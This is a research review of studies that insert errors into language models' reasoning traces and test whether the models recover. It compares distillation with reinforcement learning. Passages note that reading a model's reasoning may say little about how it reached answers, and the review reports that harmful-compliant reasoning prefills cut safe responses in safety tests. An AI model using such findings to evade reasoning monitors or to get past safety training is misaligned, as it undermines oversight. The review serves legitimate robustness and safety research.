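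Without an inserted error, models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of all traces. Phan and colleagues conclude that models hardly use their hidden ability in ordinary reasoning. The comparison with inserted errors exaggerates the difference, because few ordinary traces reach a wrong conclusion. R1-Llama-8B, the model with the 1.9% figure, reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of traces, so it recovered in about 11% of those. The questions in those traces were also ones it had trouble with, whereas the inserted errors mostly affected questions it could solve easily.

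### Easy and hard questions

If many recoveries come from doing the work again, they should become rarer as the work gets harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found this pattern in two ordinary models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut the trace there and let the model continue. On word problems they changed numbers or operations. On the other questions they inserted text, for example a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The table shows normal accuracy and the share of wrong answers after an alteration, in per cent:

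| Questions | Gemma, normal accuracy | Gemma, wrong after alteration | Llama, normal accuracy | Llama, wrong after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model reaches its answer to an easy question whatever its written reasoning contains, but depends on that reasoning for hard questions. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning may therefore reveal little about how it answered an easy question. On a hard question, the model may act on a mistake before a monitor can intervene.

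The gradient could also come from the type of alteration, since the word problems were altered differently. To check this, text was inserted into word problems as well, and Gemma went wrong only 6.5% of the time. When numbers were changed in long arithmetic expressions, it went wrong 64.5% of the time. The exam questions are another check, because they share one format and one set of alterations. Gemma's error rate on them ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of global facts.

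The type of alteration still matters for some problems. On the same long arithmetic expressions, inserted text led Gemma to a wrong answer 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less often than changed numbers. A statistical model that Jia and Mu fitted to all the results attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration. These overall shares don't reflect the large effect on arithmetic, and they exclude any variation the statistical model doesn't explain.

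Luck may account for part of the gradient, because questions were kept after a single success. On college mathematics, Gemma answered 36% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so many of the questions kept were probably lucky successes. Jia and Mu don't report a control with a correct inserted step, which would show how much of the 52.2% of wrong answers on this subject was due to the error. They do show that continuations ending in wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording than continuations that ignored the alteration, so the inserted text had some influence.

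They also tested R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which gave wrong answers after only 2.7 to 16.8% of alterations. They attribute this to its training, but they altered the solution it wrote after its reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If the untouched reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well this model recovers from mistakes in its reasoning.

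### Correct steps with a wrong result

A model can also start from sound reasoning and give a wrong answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, changed only the results stated at the end of a trace's calculations. The equivalent in the two-digit problem would be a trace that correctly reaches 8N = 512 and then states N = 65.

Their traces came from DeepSeek-R1 as it added and multiplied very long numbers and worked on six word problems. They pasted each altered trace into the user's message after the question, rather than prefilling it, and introduced it as the model's previous thought. A model might reasonably trust what it is told is its own earlier work.

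In one example, the correct product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 is 159,973,388,714,262, and the inserted mistake changed one digit, turning 388 into 389 in the middle of the number. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and got every partial sum right until the last addition. There it added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, which gives the correct product, but it wrote the altered total it had been given, which is one million too high.

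On the word problems, the experimenters scored each model from 0.5, if it resisted the altered digit completely, to 1, if it adopted it. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, while OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini 0.50. When the experimenters told the models that the earlier thinking was wrong and wrote the start of a reply rejecting it, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 improved to 0.50. These figures come from only six questions. On three of them, DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer, so its score probably rests on the other three.

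On those three questions, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for 14 to 18 seconds with the altered trace, compared with 74 to 150 seconds originally. Cui and colleagues suggest that it relied on the supplied result and checked it only superficially. Changes to more digits were generally easier to resist, which agrees with what Yee and colleagues found for larger errors. On the additions, removing the trace's self-checking passages lowered the average score from 0.875 to 0.5. Those passages may have made the altered result look already checked.

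A model's answer can depend heavily on the result stated at the end of its trace without depending on the steps before it. If an experimenter inserts an error in an early step and the model still answers correctly, the experimenter may conclude that the model ignores its trace, even though it would have copied a wrong result stated at the end.

### What to record besides the final answer

The studies distinguish explicit from silent correction in different ways. Yee and colleagues count a correction as explicit only if the model identifies the error. Phan and colleagues compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer, so a trace that used 7 in place of 6 without mentioning the change would count as an explicit correction. Jia and Mu asked a language model to classify each continuation, and the share of right answers it classed as silent corrections ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%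 across four versions of the prompt.

They then had two readers classify 500 continuations. The readers agreed with each other on 97.4%, so clear criteria can make the distinction reliable. Their labels matched the paper's original labels on only 76.0%, mostly because the original labels counted models as correcting themselves when the models had never engaged with the error. The readers also found that some answers scored as wrong on the hard reasoning tasks were right. In a random sample of these tasks, they counted 24% of answers as wrong, compared with 44% in the original labels, so the effect of difficulty is smaller than it appears in the table.

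An experimenter who keeps the full continuations can record several things that separate the possible causes of a right answer:

- **Whether the model names the error.** A general expression of doubt is not enough. In one of Phan and colleagues' variants, R1-Qwen-32B wrote that something didn't seem right, repeated that Janet used 6 eggs and concluded again that she made $20.
- **Where the correction happens.** It can come straight after the error, later in the trace or only in the solution written afterwards.
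- **Whether later steps use the wrong value.** This is best checked by reading or by redoing the calculations. Counting reused words is too crude for single traces. On the word problems, continuations that ignored the alteration still contained 27% of the words and numbers it had introduced, against 38% for those that followed it.
- **What the model answers without the trace.** If it is usually right when asked to answer immediately, a right answer after an injection is weak evidence of correction.

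For the wrong equation in the two-digit problem, the records would typically look like this:

| How the model reached 64 | Names the error | Later steps use 20 instead of 12 | Answer without any trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | Yes | No, or only until the correction | Often wrong |
| Silent correction in the trace | No | No | Often wrong |
| Solved again after the trace | No | Yes, to the end of the trace | Right or wrong |
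| Answer independent of the trace | No | Either | Usually right |
| Guess from the options | No | Yes | Right about as often as chance |

A well-chosen insertion can make these records easier to interpret. A model is unlikely to reach 65 except through the equation with 20, so an answer of 65 shows that it followed the error. The question should either have no answer options or include 65 among them. Otherwise, a model that follows the error might answer 64 because it is the nearest option.

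## Do distilled models inherit their teacher's ability to recover?

Li and Goyal noticed that published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generally recovered less often than those distilled from QwQ-32B or from Qwen3 models. On the easier mathematics questions, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered from 60.6% of distractions, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, which is the same size but was distilled from QwQ-32B, recovered from 95.2%. These two models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so Li and Goyal trained their own students, changing only the teacher.

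### One student, three teachers

They chose three teachers with similar benchmark scores in mathematics and very different recovery rates:

| Teacher | Benchmark average (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

The students were pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Li and Goyal fine-tuned a separate copy on each teacher's correct traces for about 8,000 mathematics questions. They saved copies of each student, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and tested each checkpoint on a 500-question benchmark and on recovery.

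Benchmark scores were similar whichever teacher wrote the traces. After step 300, or roughly two and a half passes through the data, students trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005). The gap appeared wherever in the trace the distraction was inserted. When Li and Goyal repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student, the gap was significant at every checkpoint.

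These significance tests compare students that have already been trained, so they don't show whether a second round of training would give the same result. Having students of three sizes partly makes up for this. AM-Thinking-32B's students came last at all three sizes, which would happen only one time in 27 if the teacher made no difference. The students differed only in the traces they learned from, so something in those traces probably caused the gap. But only one of the three teachers was fragile, and students of other fragile teachers may not inherit the weakness.

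A student's recovery rate can still be far from its teacher's. OpenThinker3-1.5B and OpenThinker3-7B recovered from 95.2% and 85.6% of distractions, more than their teacher QwQ-32B. Qwen3-1.7B recovered from 98.4%, while Qwen3-32B, one of its two teachers, recovered from 71.8%. The four published students of DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 60.6% to 81.4%. The starting model, its size and the amount of data evidently affect recovery too.

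### Is fragility a matter of style?

Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the teacher's style of reasoning, because the training traces were all correct. But a correct trace can include repaired errors, and AM-Thinking-32B's traces might include fewer repairs for a student to copy, or differ in length. "Style" here covers everything about the traces except correctness, and the experiment didn't measure any particular feature of it.

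In the published models, keeping the model's own opening paragraph before a distraction shrank the recovery gap between AM-Thinking-32B and QwQ-32B from 46 points to 22. About half of AM-Thinking-32B's disadvantage therefore depends on losing its opening, and the rest must have another cause. Nobody has tested whether its students depend on their openings in the same way.

Other studies support the more general claim that distilled models pick up their teacher's way of writing. *ReJump* (2025) represents each trace as a tree of reasoning steps with jumps between them. In most of its comparisons, the distilled models' reasoning was structured more like their teacher's than like that of the model they started from.

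Distillation can also remove a student's existing habit of backtracking. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces by a larger model, Kimi K3, to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, all of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a backtracking phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After distillation, 13% did, close to the teacher's 11%. The teacher had been asked for concise traces and could see the correct product as it wrote, so it had little reason to backtrack. The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% over the same training, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the drop in backtracking.

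*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a milder case, measured on 80 problems with 100 attempts at each. After SFT, the model backtracked about a fifth less on successful attempts and over a third less on failed ones. Its traces still grew 17% longer on average, so a long trace is not evidence of much checking.

These studies counted habits and didn't insert errors, and a student can copy the habit of backtracking without its benefit. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gives examples of R1-Qwen-32B answering factual questions, where it writes "Wait" and then keeps its first hypothesis. When Aneesh and colleagues told their student to consider alternatives, it backtracked 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that distillation raises accuracy mainly by improving a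 model's first answer, and that later reflection adds little.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a student can also inherit useful backtracking, in an idealised task where the model predicts each step from the previous one alone. A student fine-tuned on the traces of an RL-trained model searches about as efficiently as its teacher and avoids the exponential growth in computation that the paper derives for ordinary SFT. The proof assumes that the teacher already backtracks efficiently, which fits Li and Goyal's finding that the choice of teacher matters.

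An experimenter could test the style explanation by adding a restatement of the question to AM-Thinking-32B's traces, or removing the expressions of doubt from QwQ-32B's, and then training new students on the edited traces. If the new students' recovery changed while their benchmark scores stayed the same, the edited feature would be part of the cause.

### A few hundred selected examples

LIMO-32B had the lowest recovery rate of the fifteen published models, and it trained on only 817 examples. Its developers argue that a small number of carefully chosen examples is enough to teach reasoning. Li and Goyal tested whether such small sets damage recovery by training Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of traces:

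- about 8,000 traces by QwQ-32B
- the same traces plus the LIMO examples, about 8,800 in all
- the LIMO examples alone
- 600 examples chosen on a similar principle, with the hardest questions and long traces.

Small sets made recovery unpredictable, though not always poor. Their checkpoints could recover at very different rates despite having similar benchmark scores. With the two larger sets, checkpoints with the same benchmark score also recovered at similar rates.

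LIMO-32B's poor result may therefore be partly due to chance. Its developers released one checkpoint, and another with the same benchmark score might have recovered much more or much less often. Developers who train on a few hundred examples and choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score have little control over how often the model recovers.

The instability could come from the small number of examples or from how they were chosen. The experiment can't separate these causes because both small sets consist of selected, difficult examples. Training on a random sample of 800 examples from the larger set would separate them. Adding the LIMO examples to the larger set did no visible harm, which suggests that the number of examples is the cause. The number of training steps may also matter. With the 64 examples per step that Li and Goyal list in their settings, one pass through 8,000 examples takes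 125 steps, and one pass through 600 takes about 9. Five passes over the small set would give the model fewer than 50 updates, and its behaviour may still be changing quickly by then.

### Finishing a correct trace

A student model learns little from a correct trace it can't follow. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the student can follow a trace before distillation. They show the student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a correct trace and sample four continuations from each. The share of right answers among the 12 continuations is the trace's "prefix recovery" for that student.

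When Li and colleagues measured prefix recovery, the text they gave the student contained no inserted error, so the student had no mistake to recover from. This would be the control condition in an error-injection experiment, except that the opening comes from another source rather than the student's own attempt. Li and colleagues also took the measurement before distillation, so their results don't show what a student inherits.

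The experiment used 1,000 traces and three Qwen3 models. The smallest model had a low success rate on half the traces, called "fragile", and a high success rate on the other half, called "robust". Traces in the two groups had similar lengths. The last column shows accuracy on competition mathematics before and after a form of distillation described below.

| Student | Fragile traces finished (%) | Robust traces finished (%) | All (%) | Competition accuracy, before and after (%) |
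|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 21.2 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.5 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 36.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8 | 99.1 | 91.9 | 48.0 → 48.0 |

Larger models finished more of the traces, and the gap between fragile and robust traces narrowed from 46 points to 14. Some narrowing was inevitable because the robust traces started at 94% and had almost no room to improve. The fragile traces were also labeled fragile based on the smallest model, so a different model would probably find some of them easy. For the smallest model, the gap fell from 66 points when it saw a quarter of the trace to 23 when it saw three quarters, by which point only the last calculation may be left.

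The paper uses prefix recovery to predict when a more expensive kind of distillation is worthwhile. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the one token that comes next in the trace. The alternative, called reverse KL, pulls the student's whole distribution over possible next tokens towards the teacher's. The two methods can push the student in different directions, and the paper measures their conflict as

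C = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the two pushes. C is 0 if they agree and 1 if they are opposite. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, traces with more conflict were harder for the smallest student to finish, with a correlation of −0.52. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the correlation was only −0.08. Reverse KL also helped the two smaller students most, and the paper concludes that it is most useful where correct traces differ widely in how easily the student can finish them.

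The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The experimenters trained all the parameters of the two smaller students, but for the larger ones they used LoRA, which requires less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In mathematics, the benefit disappeared at the size where the training method changed, while in programming it shrank but stayed slightly positive. The gains are also small in absolute terms. On the programming benchmark, which has 164 problems, the two smaller students solved six and four more problems.

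Prefix recovery still helps interpret an injection experiment, because recovering from a mistake takes two steps. The model has to get back to sound reasoning and then finish the problem. If a model gets back after 90% of injections and finishes 80% of the time from there, its recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and most of its failures come from the second step. Distillation could improve either step, and a higher recovery rate alone wouldn't show which.

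### Traces a student can reach

Zhu and colleagues use the student's own probabilities to choose its training data, and they start from the student's mistakes to counter exposure bias. The student attempts each question five times. If at least three attempts are wrong, the method checks whether the wrong answers match. Repeating the same wrong answer suggests a fixed misconception, while scattered wrong answers suggest that the student has no stable approach. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives a different prompt in each case, and a third prompt for questions the student usually gets right. It then writes five corrections that keep the student's reasoning up to the first error and continue from there.

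From the corrections that reach the right answer, the method picks the one the student would be most likely to write. It scores only the first eight sentences after the error:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | question, kept reasoning, earlier tokens of the correction)

where p is the student's probability and n is the number of tokens in those sentences. A score of −0.5 means that the student gives the tokens a typical probability of 61%, and a score of −1.2 means 30%. In the two-digit problem, suppose the student wrote 500 + N = 9N − 20. A correction that rereads the problem and replaces 20 with 12 would probably score higher than one that switches to an unfamiliar method, even if both end in 64. Zhu and colleagues leave out later sentences because they follow from an already corrected context and are easy for the student whichever correction it reads.

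They compared this choice with two simpler ones on the same questions. The figures are average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Training example for each question | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solution, written from the question alone | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Correction with the highest score | 79.0 | 80.0 |

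Choosing by score added 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math. Most of the method's benefit came from tailoring the prompts to the kind of error. With one prompt for all errors, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.9%, below what it reached with the teacher's plain solutions. Scoring only two or four sentences gave 77.1% and 76.7%, about the same as a random choice. The experimenters picked eight sentences because it did best on the same five sets they used to report their results, so the benefit of choosing by score is probably somewhat overstated.

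None of these figures measures recovery from an inserted mistake. In 90% of the training examples, the input includes the student's complete wrong attempt, and the student learns to write a corrected solution after it. That may help a model review a finished attempt without helping it stop partway through one.

Selecting text by its probability may also weaken recovery. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a filter of this kind cut self-correction markers in a set of distillation data from 8.53 to 0.58 per example. A model is often uncertain when it writes "Wait", so these words tend to have low probability. The filter removed individual passages from traces, which could leave gaps in the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by keeping each correction whole and not scoring the short diagnosis of the error before it. Their score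 could still favour corrections that proceed confidently over those that stop to check. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a method that repairs the student's own reasoning and uses the result for distillation, which reduces the need to find a teacher's trace that suits the student.

### Distilled and RL-trained models with the same starting point

If distillation passes on a teacher's weaknesses, a model trained by RL alone might avoid them. The closest comparison comes from four published models in the Qwen2.5-32B family, which Li and Goyal tested in the same way. All figures are recovery rates on the easier mathematics questions, in per cent:

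| Model | Training | Distraction at the start | Average over positions | Average with own first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RL | 53.0 | 79.7 | 79.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 21.0 | 69.8 | 84.7 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distillation, then RL | 16.5 | 33.4 | 57.1 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 18.0 | 29.3 | 56.8 |

QwQ-32B recovered more often than R1-Qwen-32B on average, but its advantage came from distractions early in the trace. When the first paragraph of the trace was kept, R1-Qwen-32B, the distilled model, did better. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, which model did better also depended on what was inserted. QwQ-32B did slightly better with an early wrong step, and R1-Qwen-32B did much better with a Wikipedia paragraph. AM-Thinking-32B shows that a final stage of RL doesn't guarantee good recovery.

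These models differ in more than their training regime, and each received distractions taken from its own reasoning. A direct test would distil one copy of a pretrained model, train another with RL alone, and insert the same passages into both. This is difficult with small models because RL needs some successes to reward. In the chemistry experiment, Aneesh and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B got 1.2% of its answers right, so it had almost nothing to learn from until distillation raised its accuracy.

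## Does reinforcement learning teach models to recover?

DeepSeek, the developer of DeepSeek-R1, has described reflection as a behaviour that emerges during RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this claim by inserting errors into the reasoning of models that had only been pretrained. These models corrected some of the errors, so RL at most strengthens an ability that pretrained models already have.

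### Self-correction during pretraining

The experimenters tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers also published these copies saved during pretraining. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and were tested on six sets of questions about mathematics, logic, code and general knowledge. In one test, the checkpoint received a solution that, in most cases, a stronger model had altered to lead to a wrong answer. In the other, it received its own failed attempt. In both tests, the checkpoint continued the text after the cue "Wait,".

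Some correction appeared after only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of the 4 trillion in a late checkpoint, when the 7-billion-parameter model followed the cue with "42.6 is not a whole number" and began the problem again. Accuracy after inserted errors rose with pretraining computation, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. On the six question sets, its correlation with the logarithm of that computation ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.09 to 0.69 for the models' own errors.

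The paper's headline counts include every combination of checkpoint and question set in which the checkpoint overcame at least one error. This is a low bar, since one set holds 9,070 altered solutions. Checkpoints met it in 231 of 240 combinations for inserted errors and in 154 of 240 for their own errors. The paper describes the second count as 64.2% of "task attempts", but it is a share of combinations.

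Rising accuracy is also ambiguous, because more pretraining makes a model better at word problems whether or not anyone has inserted a mistake. The experimenters counted every right answer as reflection, even if the text never mentioned the error. How often checkpoints named an error is better evidence, since it includes failed attempts at correction. This rate rose with pretraining on every question set. For the models' own errors, it rose much more reliably than accuracy did, so the checkpoints learned to point out their own errors sooner than they learned to fix them. But every checkpoint of the same size had got the questions in that test wrong, so success was unlikely.

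To find out what "Wait," contributed, the experimenters compared it with no cue and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," was close to a weighted average:

accuracy = e × A_told + (1 − e) × A_none

Here e is the share of continuations that name an error, A_told is accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and A_none is accuracy without a cue, counting only successes that don't name the error. For example, if e were 40%, A_told 60% and A_none 10%, accuracy would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. If e rose to 70%, accuracy would reach 45% even if the model got no better at mathematics. In the experiment, e rose with pretraining. RL might raise it further, or make the model look for errors without a cue.

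### RL after distillation

Li and Goyal tested the effect of RL on two students they had distilled from AM-Thinking-32B, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both had inherited its poor recovery. Li and Goyal ended the distillation at step 400, when benchmark scores and recovery had both stopped improving, and continued with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics questions. They inserted nothing into the students' reasoning during this training. Recovery from distractions rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, while benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points. The two students caught up with those of the two more robust teachers, whereas another 100 steps of distillation produced no comparable gain.

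Better mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain the gain in recovery. If RL had only made the models 7.6 points better at solving the questions, recovery could have risen by at most 7.6 points. The rest must come from the models returning to the question more often.

The experiment covers two student models of the same teacher, chosen because they recovered badly and so had a lot of room to improve. The teacher had been trained with RL after distillation and still did not recover well.

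Across their fifteen published models, Li and Goyal saw no consistent advantage for RL. Qwen3-32B, which learned to reason through RL without distillation, recovered from 71.8% of distractions on the easier mathematics questions, while the distilled Qwen3-8B recovered from 85.9%. But two of the fifteen allow a closer comparison. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both R1-Qwen-1.5B with further RL on mathematics questions, and both recovered far more often than the model they started from. All figures are percentages:

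| | R1-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepMath-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | 47.5 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| Recovery, mathematics | 60.6 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| Recovery, mathematics, own first paragraph kept | 89.5 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Recovery, programming | 40.6 | 65.1 | 74.6 |

The gains in mathematics are close to those in the controlled experiment, with recovery rising about 22 and 27 points and benchmark scores rising 7 or 8. Programming improved as much or more. RL cut the failure rate by more than half whether or not the model kept its own first paragraph, so it does more than help the model replace a lost restatement of the question. These results suggest that RL helps a given model recover from distractions, and that comparisons between unrelated models hide this effect because the models start from different points.

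### RL after training on wrong solutions

RL can also undo other effects of SFT. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school word problems with deliberately damaged solutions. They ran 361 versions of the experiment, varying the type of error, whether it came first or last in the solution, whether the reasoning or the answer was wrong, and the share of damaged examples. When an error came early, a program recalculated everything after it to carry the mistake through to the end. They then trained each model with GRPO on the undamaged questions.

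A question counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. With SFT alone, accuracy fell from 43.6% on clean examples to 13.8% when every example was damaged. After RL, it was about 60% at every level of damage, and the worst of the 361 versions was only 1.8 points below the result for clean examples. RL without SFT reached only 35.0%. Yet eight three-line examples containing nonsense such as 655 + 115 = 26 were enough preparation for RL to reach 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on full, correct solutions.

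Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model the layout of a reasoning trace and RL teaches it to reason. This partly fits Li and Goyal's finding that RL erased the weakness their student models inherited. But Li and Goyal attribute that weakness to the teacher's style, which sounds more like layout than reasoning. The two accounts are compatible only if "layout" means little more than where the reasoning and the answer go.

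Misra and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions and never inserted a mistake after RL. Their models may make fewer mistakes but still follow an inserted one to the end. There is some evidence of this from an RL run they used to collect typical errors, where early errors in wrong answers usually carried through to the final line. But they examined only traces with wrong answers, which would usually leave out any trace in which the model had repaired its error.

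### Ordinary RL and RL with flawed openings

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) obtained a result that seems to contradict Li and Goyal's. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on competition mathematics in four separate runs. One run used only ordinary questions. In the other three, some attempts began with a flawed step, which contained a calculation error in one run, a reasoning error in another, and either kind in the last. They then tested the trained models on 100 new problems, with and without a flawed opening step written by GPT-4o-mini.

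One opening gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, but the correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. The problem concerns a square and a heptagon. For the square, the false formula gives 360 degrees instead of 90, so a model could detect the error immediately by applying the formula there.

| Training | Right without a flawed step (%) | Right after a flawed step (%) |
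|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31 | 20 |
| RL on ordinary questions | 41 | 19 |
| RL, calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| RL, reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| RL, both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Amjith and colleagues conclude that ordinary RL makes a model more susceptible to misleading openings and that including flawed openings in training corrects this. The first claim rests on a difference of one problem out of 100 (20% versus 19%), and the second on a difference of five. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the five-problem difference would be about 6 percentage points, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap.

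The results also look different if robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy. The untuned model lost 11 points to the flawed step, the model with ordinary RL lost 22, and the models that had trained on flawed steps lost 15 to 17. By that measure, all the RL-trained models were more fragile than the untuned one. The table best supports a plainer conclusion, that ordinary RL seems to have raised accuracy on unaltered problems but not after a flawed step.

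Li and Goyal's students, by contrast, gained much more in recovery than on the benchmark. Chance could explain part of the contrast. The 95% interval for the change after ordinary RL runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 10, so a modest improvement is quite possible. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because Li and Goyal test recovery on questions the model can solve, while Amjith and colleagues also include questions it can't. At least three other differences between the studies could matter.

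The starting models differed. Li and Goyal began with students that recovered badly, while the other Qwen3 models they tested recovered well from distractions, so Qwen3-4B may have had less to gain. Qwen3-4B's score of 31% is also oddly low. Li and Goyal measured 92.1% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, on the 500 problems from which Amjith and colleagues took their 100. Amjith and colleagues allowed only 1,024 tokens per attempt in training. With so few tokens, a model that stops to re-examine a step can run out before it answers and lose the reward, so RL may teach it to finish quickly.

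Recovering from different kinds of inserted errors also requires different skills, so RL could make a model better at returning to its question after a distraction without making it better at checking a flawed step.

The third difference is the amount of training. Amjith and colleagues ran GRPO for 150 steps on 500 problems, with two attempts per problem. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when both attempts are right or both are wrong. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, as it did for the untuned model after a flawed step, one is right and the other wrong only 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. With eight attempts, there would be at least one right and one wrong 83% of the time. This may have been too little training to change how the model handles errors.

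Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so each explanation is still a conjecture. The best evidence comes from an experiment that started from R1-Qwen-1.5B, as DeepScaleR and DeepMath did.

### Starting RL from a failed attempt

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* addresses the problem that a model learns little from RL on questions it almost always solves, because nearly all its attempts earn the same reward. The strength of the training signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of success. The square root falls from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.22 when p is 95%.

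The remedy is to start the model from its own rare failures. The experimenters let R1-Qwen-1.5B attempt each of about 7,500 mathematics questions 128 times and picked the 2,147 that it solved almost always but not every time. For each of these, they took one failed attempt and cut it off at nine different points. They kept the opening from which the model's success rate was closest to half, then ran RL with that opening attached to the question, so the model could earn the reward only by recovering from it.

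Training on the openings of failed attempts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RL reached 40.7% on the same questions and 40.9% on the full set of 7,500. Training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty questions worked about as well as training on the failed openings, reaching 44.0%. Choosing carefully where to cut the failed attempts made little difference, since cutting them all in the middle gave 44.3%.

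More relevant here is the paper's recovery test, in which each model continued from cuts in its own attempts at 131 questions. The figures are accuracy in per cent, from the question alone and after 30% of a failed or successful attempt:

| Training of R1-Qwen-1.5B | Question alone | After a failed opening | After a successful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| RL, easy questions | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
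| RL, medium questions | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| RL from failed openings, cut for 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| RL from failed openings, cut in the middle | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Ordinary RL didn't improve recovery from the model's own failed openings. After RL on medium questions, the model did better when it started from the question alone and slightly worse when it continued from a failed opening. RL that started from failed openings raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points when the model continued from them.

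DeepScaleR-1.5B began as the same model, and the medium questions came from the collection its developers used for RL. Yet it recovered from distractions much more often than its parent did. The starting model can't account for the difference, so the remaining explanations are the kind of error and the amount of training. The kind of error seems likelier, because a failed opening, unlike a distraction, stays on the right question. But the released models probably had far more RL, and DeepMath's collection alone holds about 103,000 questions.

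The rows are also not strictly comparable, because each model continued its own failures, and a better model's failures may be harder to escape. With only 131 questions, differences of one or two points are noise.

When given a successful opening, models trained on failed openings did about 5 points worse than the untrained model. The performance gap between good and bad openings shrank from 32 points to 19 or fewer. So these models depend less on the preceding text, whether it is good or bad, but this doesn't show that they can tell the difference. A model that often starts the problem over would show the same pattern.

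### Flawed openings in safety training

In safety training, the flawed opening can be reasoning that treats a harmful request as acceptable. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how such openings affect safety. They asked models 313 harmful questions and had another model judge whether each response was safe. R1-Qwen-32B gave safe responses 72.2% of the time, but only 35.1% when its reasoning began with 200 words by R1-Qwen-1.5B, the least safe model in the test. R1-Qwen-1.5B improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from 200 words by R1-Qwen-32B.

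The RECAP training method starts the model's reasoning with a flawed opening in part of an RL run. For harmful requests, the opening goes along with the request, and for harmless requests that sound dangerous, it leans towards refusing. The reward depends on the final response, so a model that follows either opening scores badly.

The training objective sums only over the tokens after the opening, starting at token ℓ + 1 if the opening has ℓ tokens. If the sum included the opening, rewarding a successful recovery would also make the model more likely to write the mistake in it.

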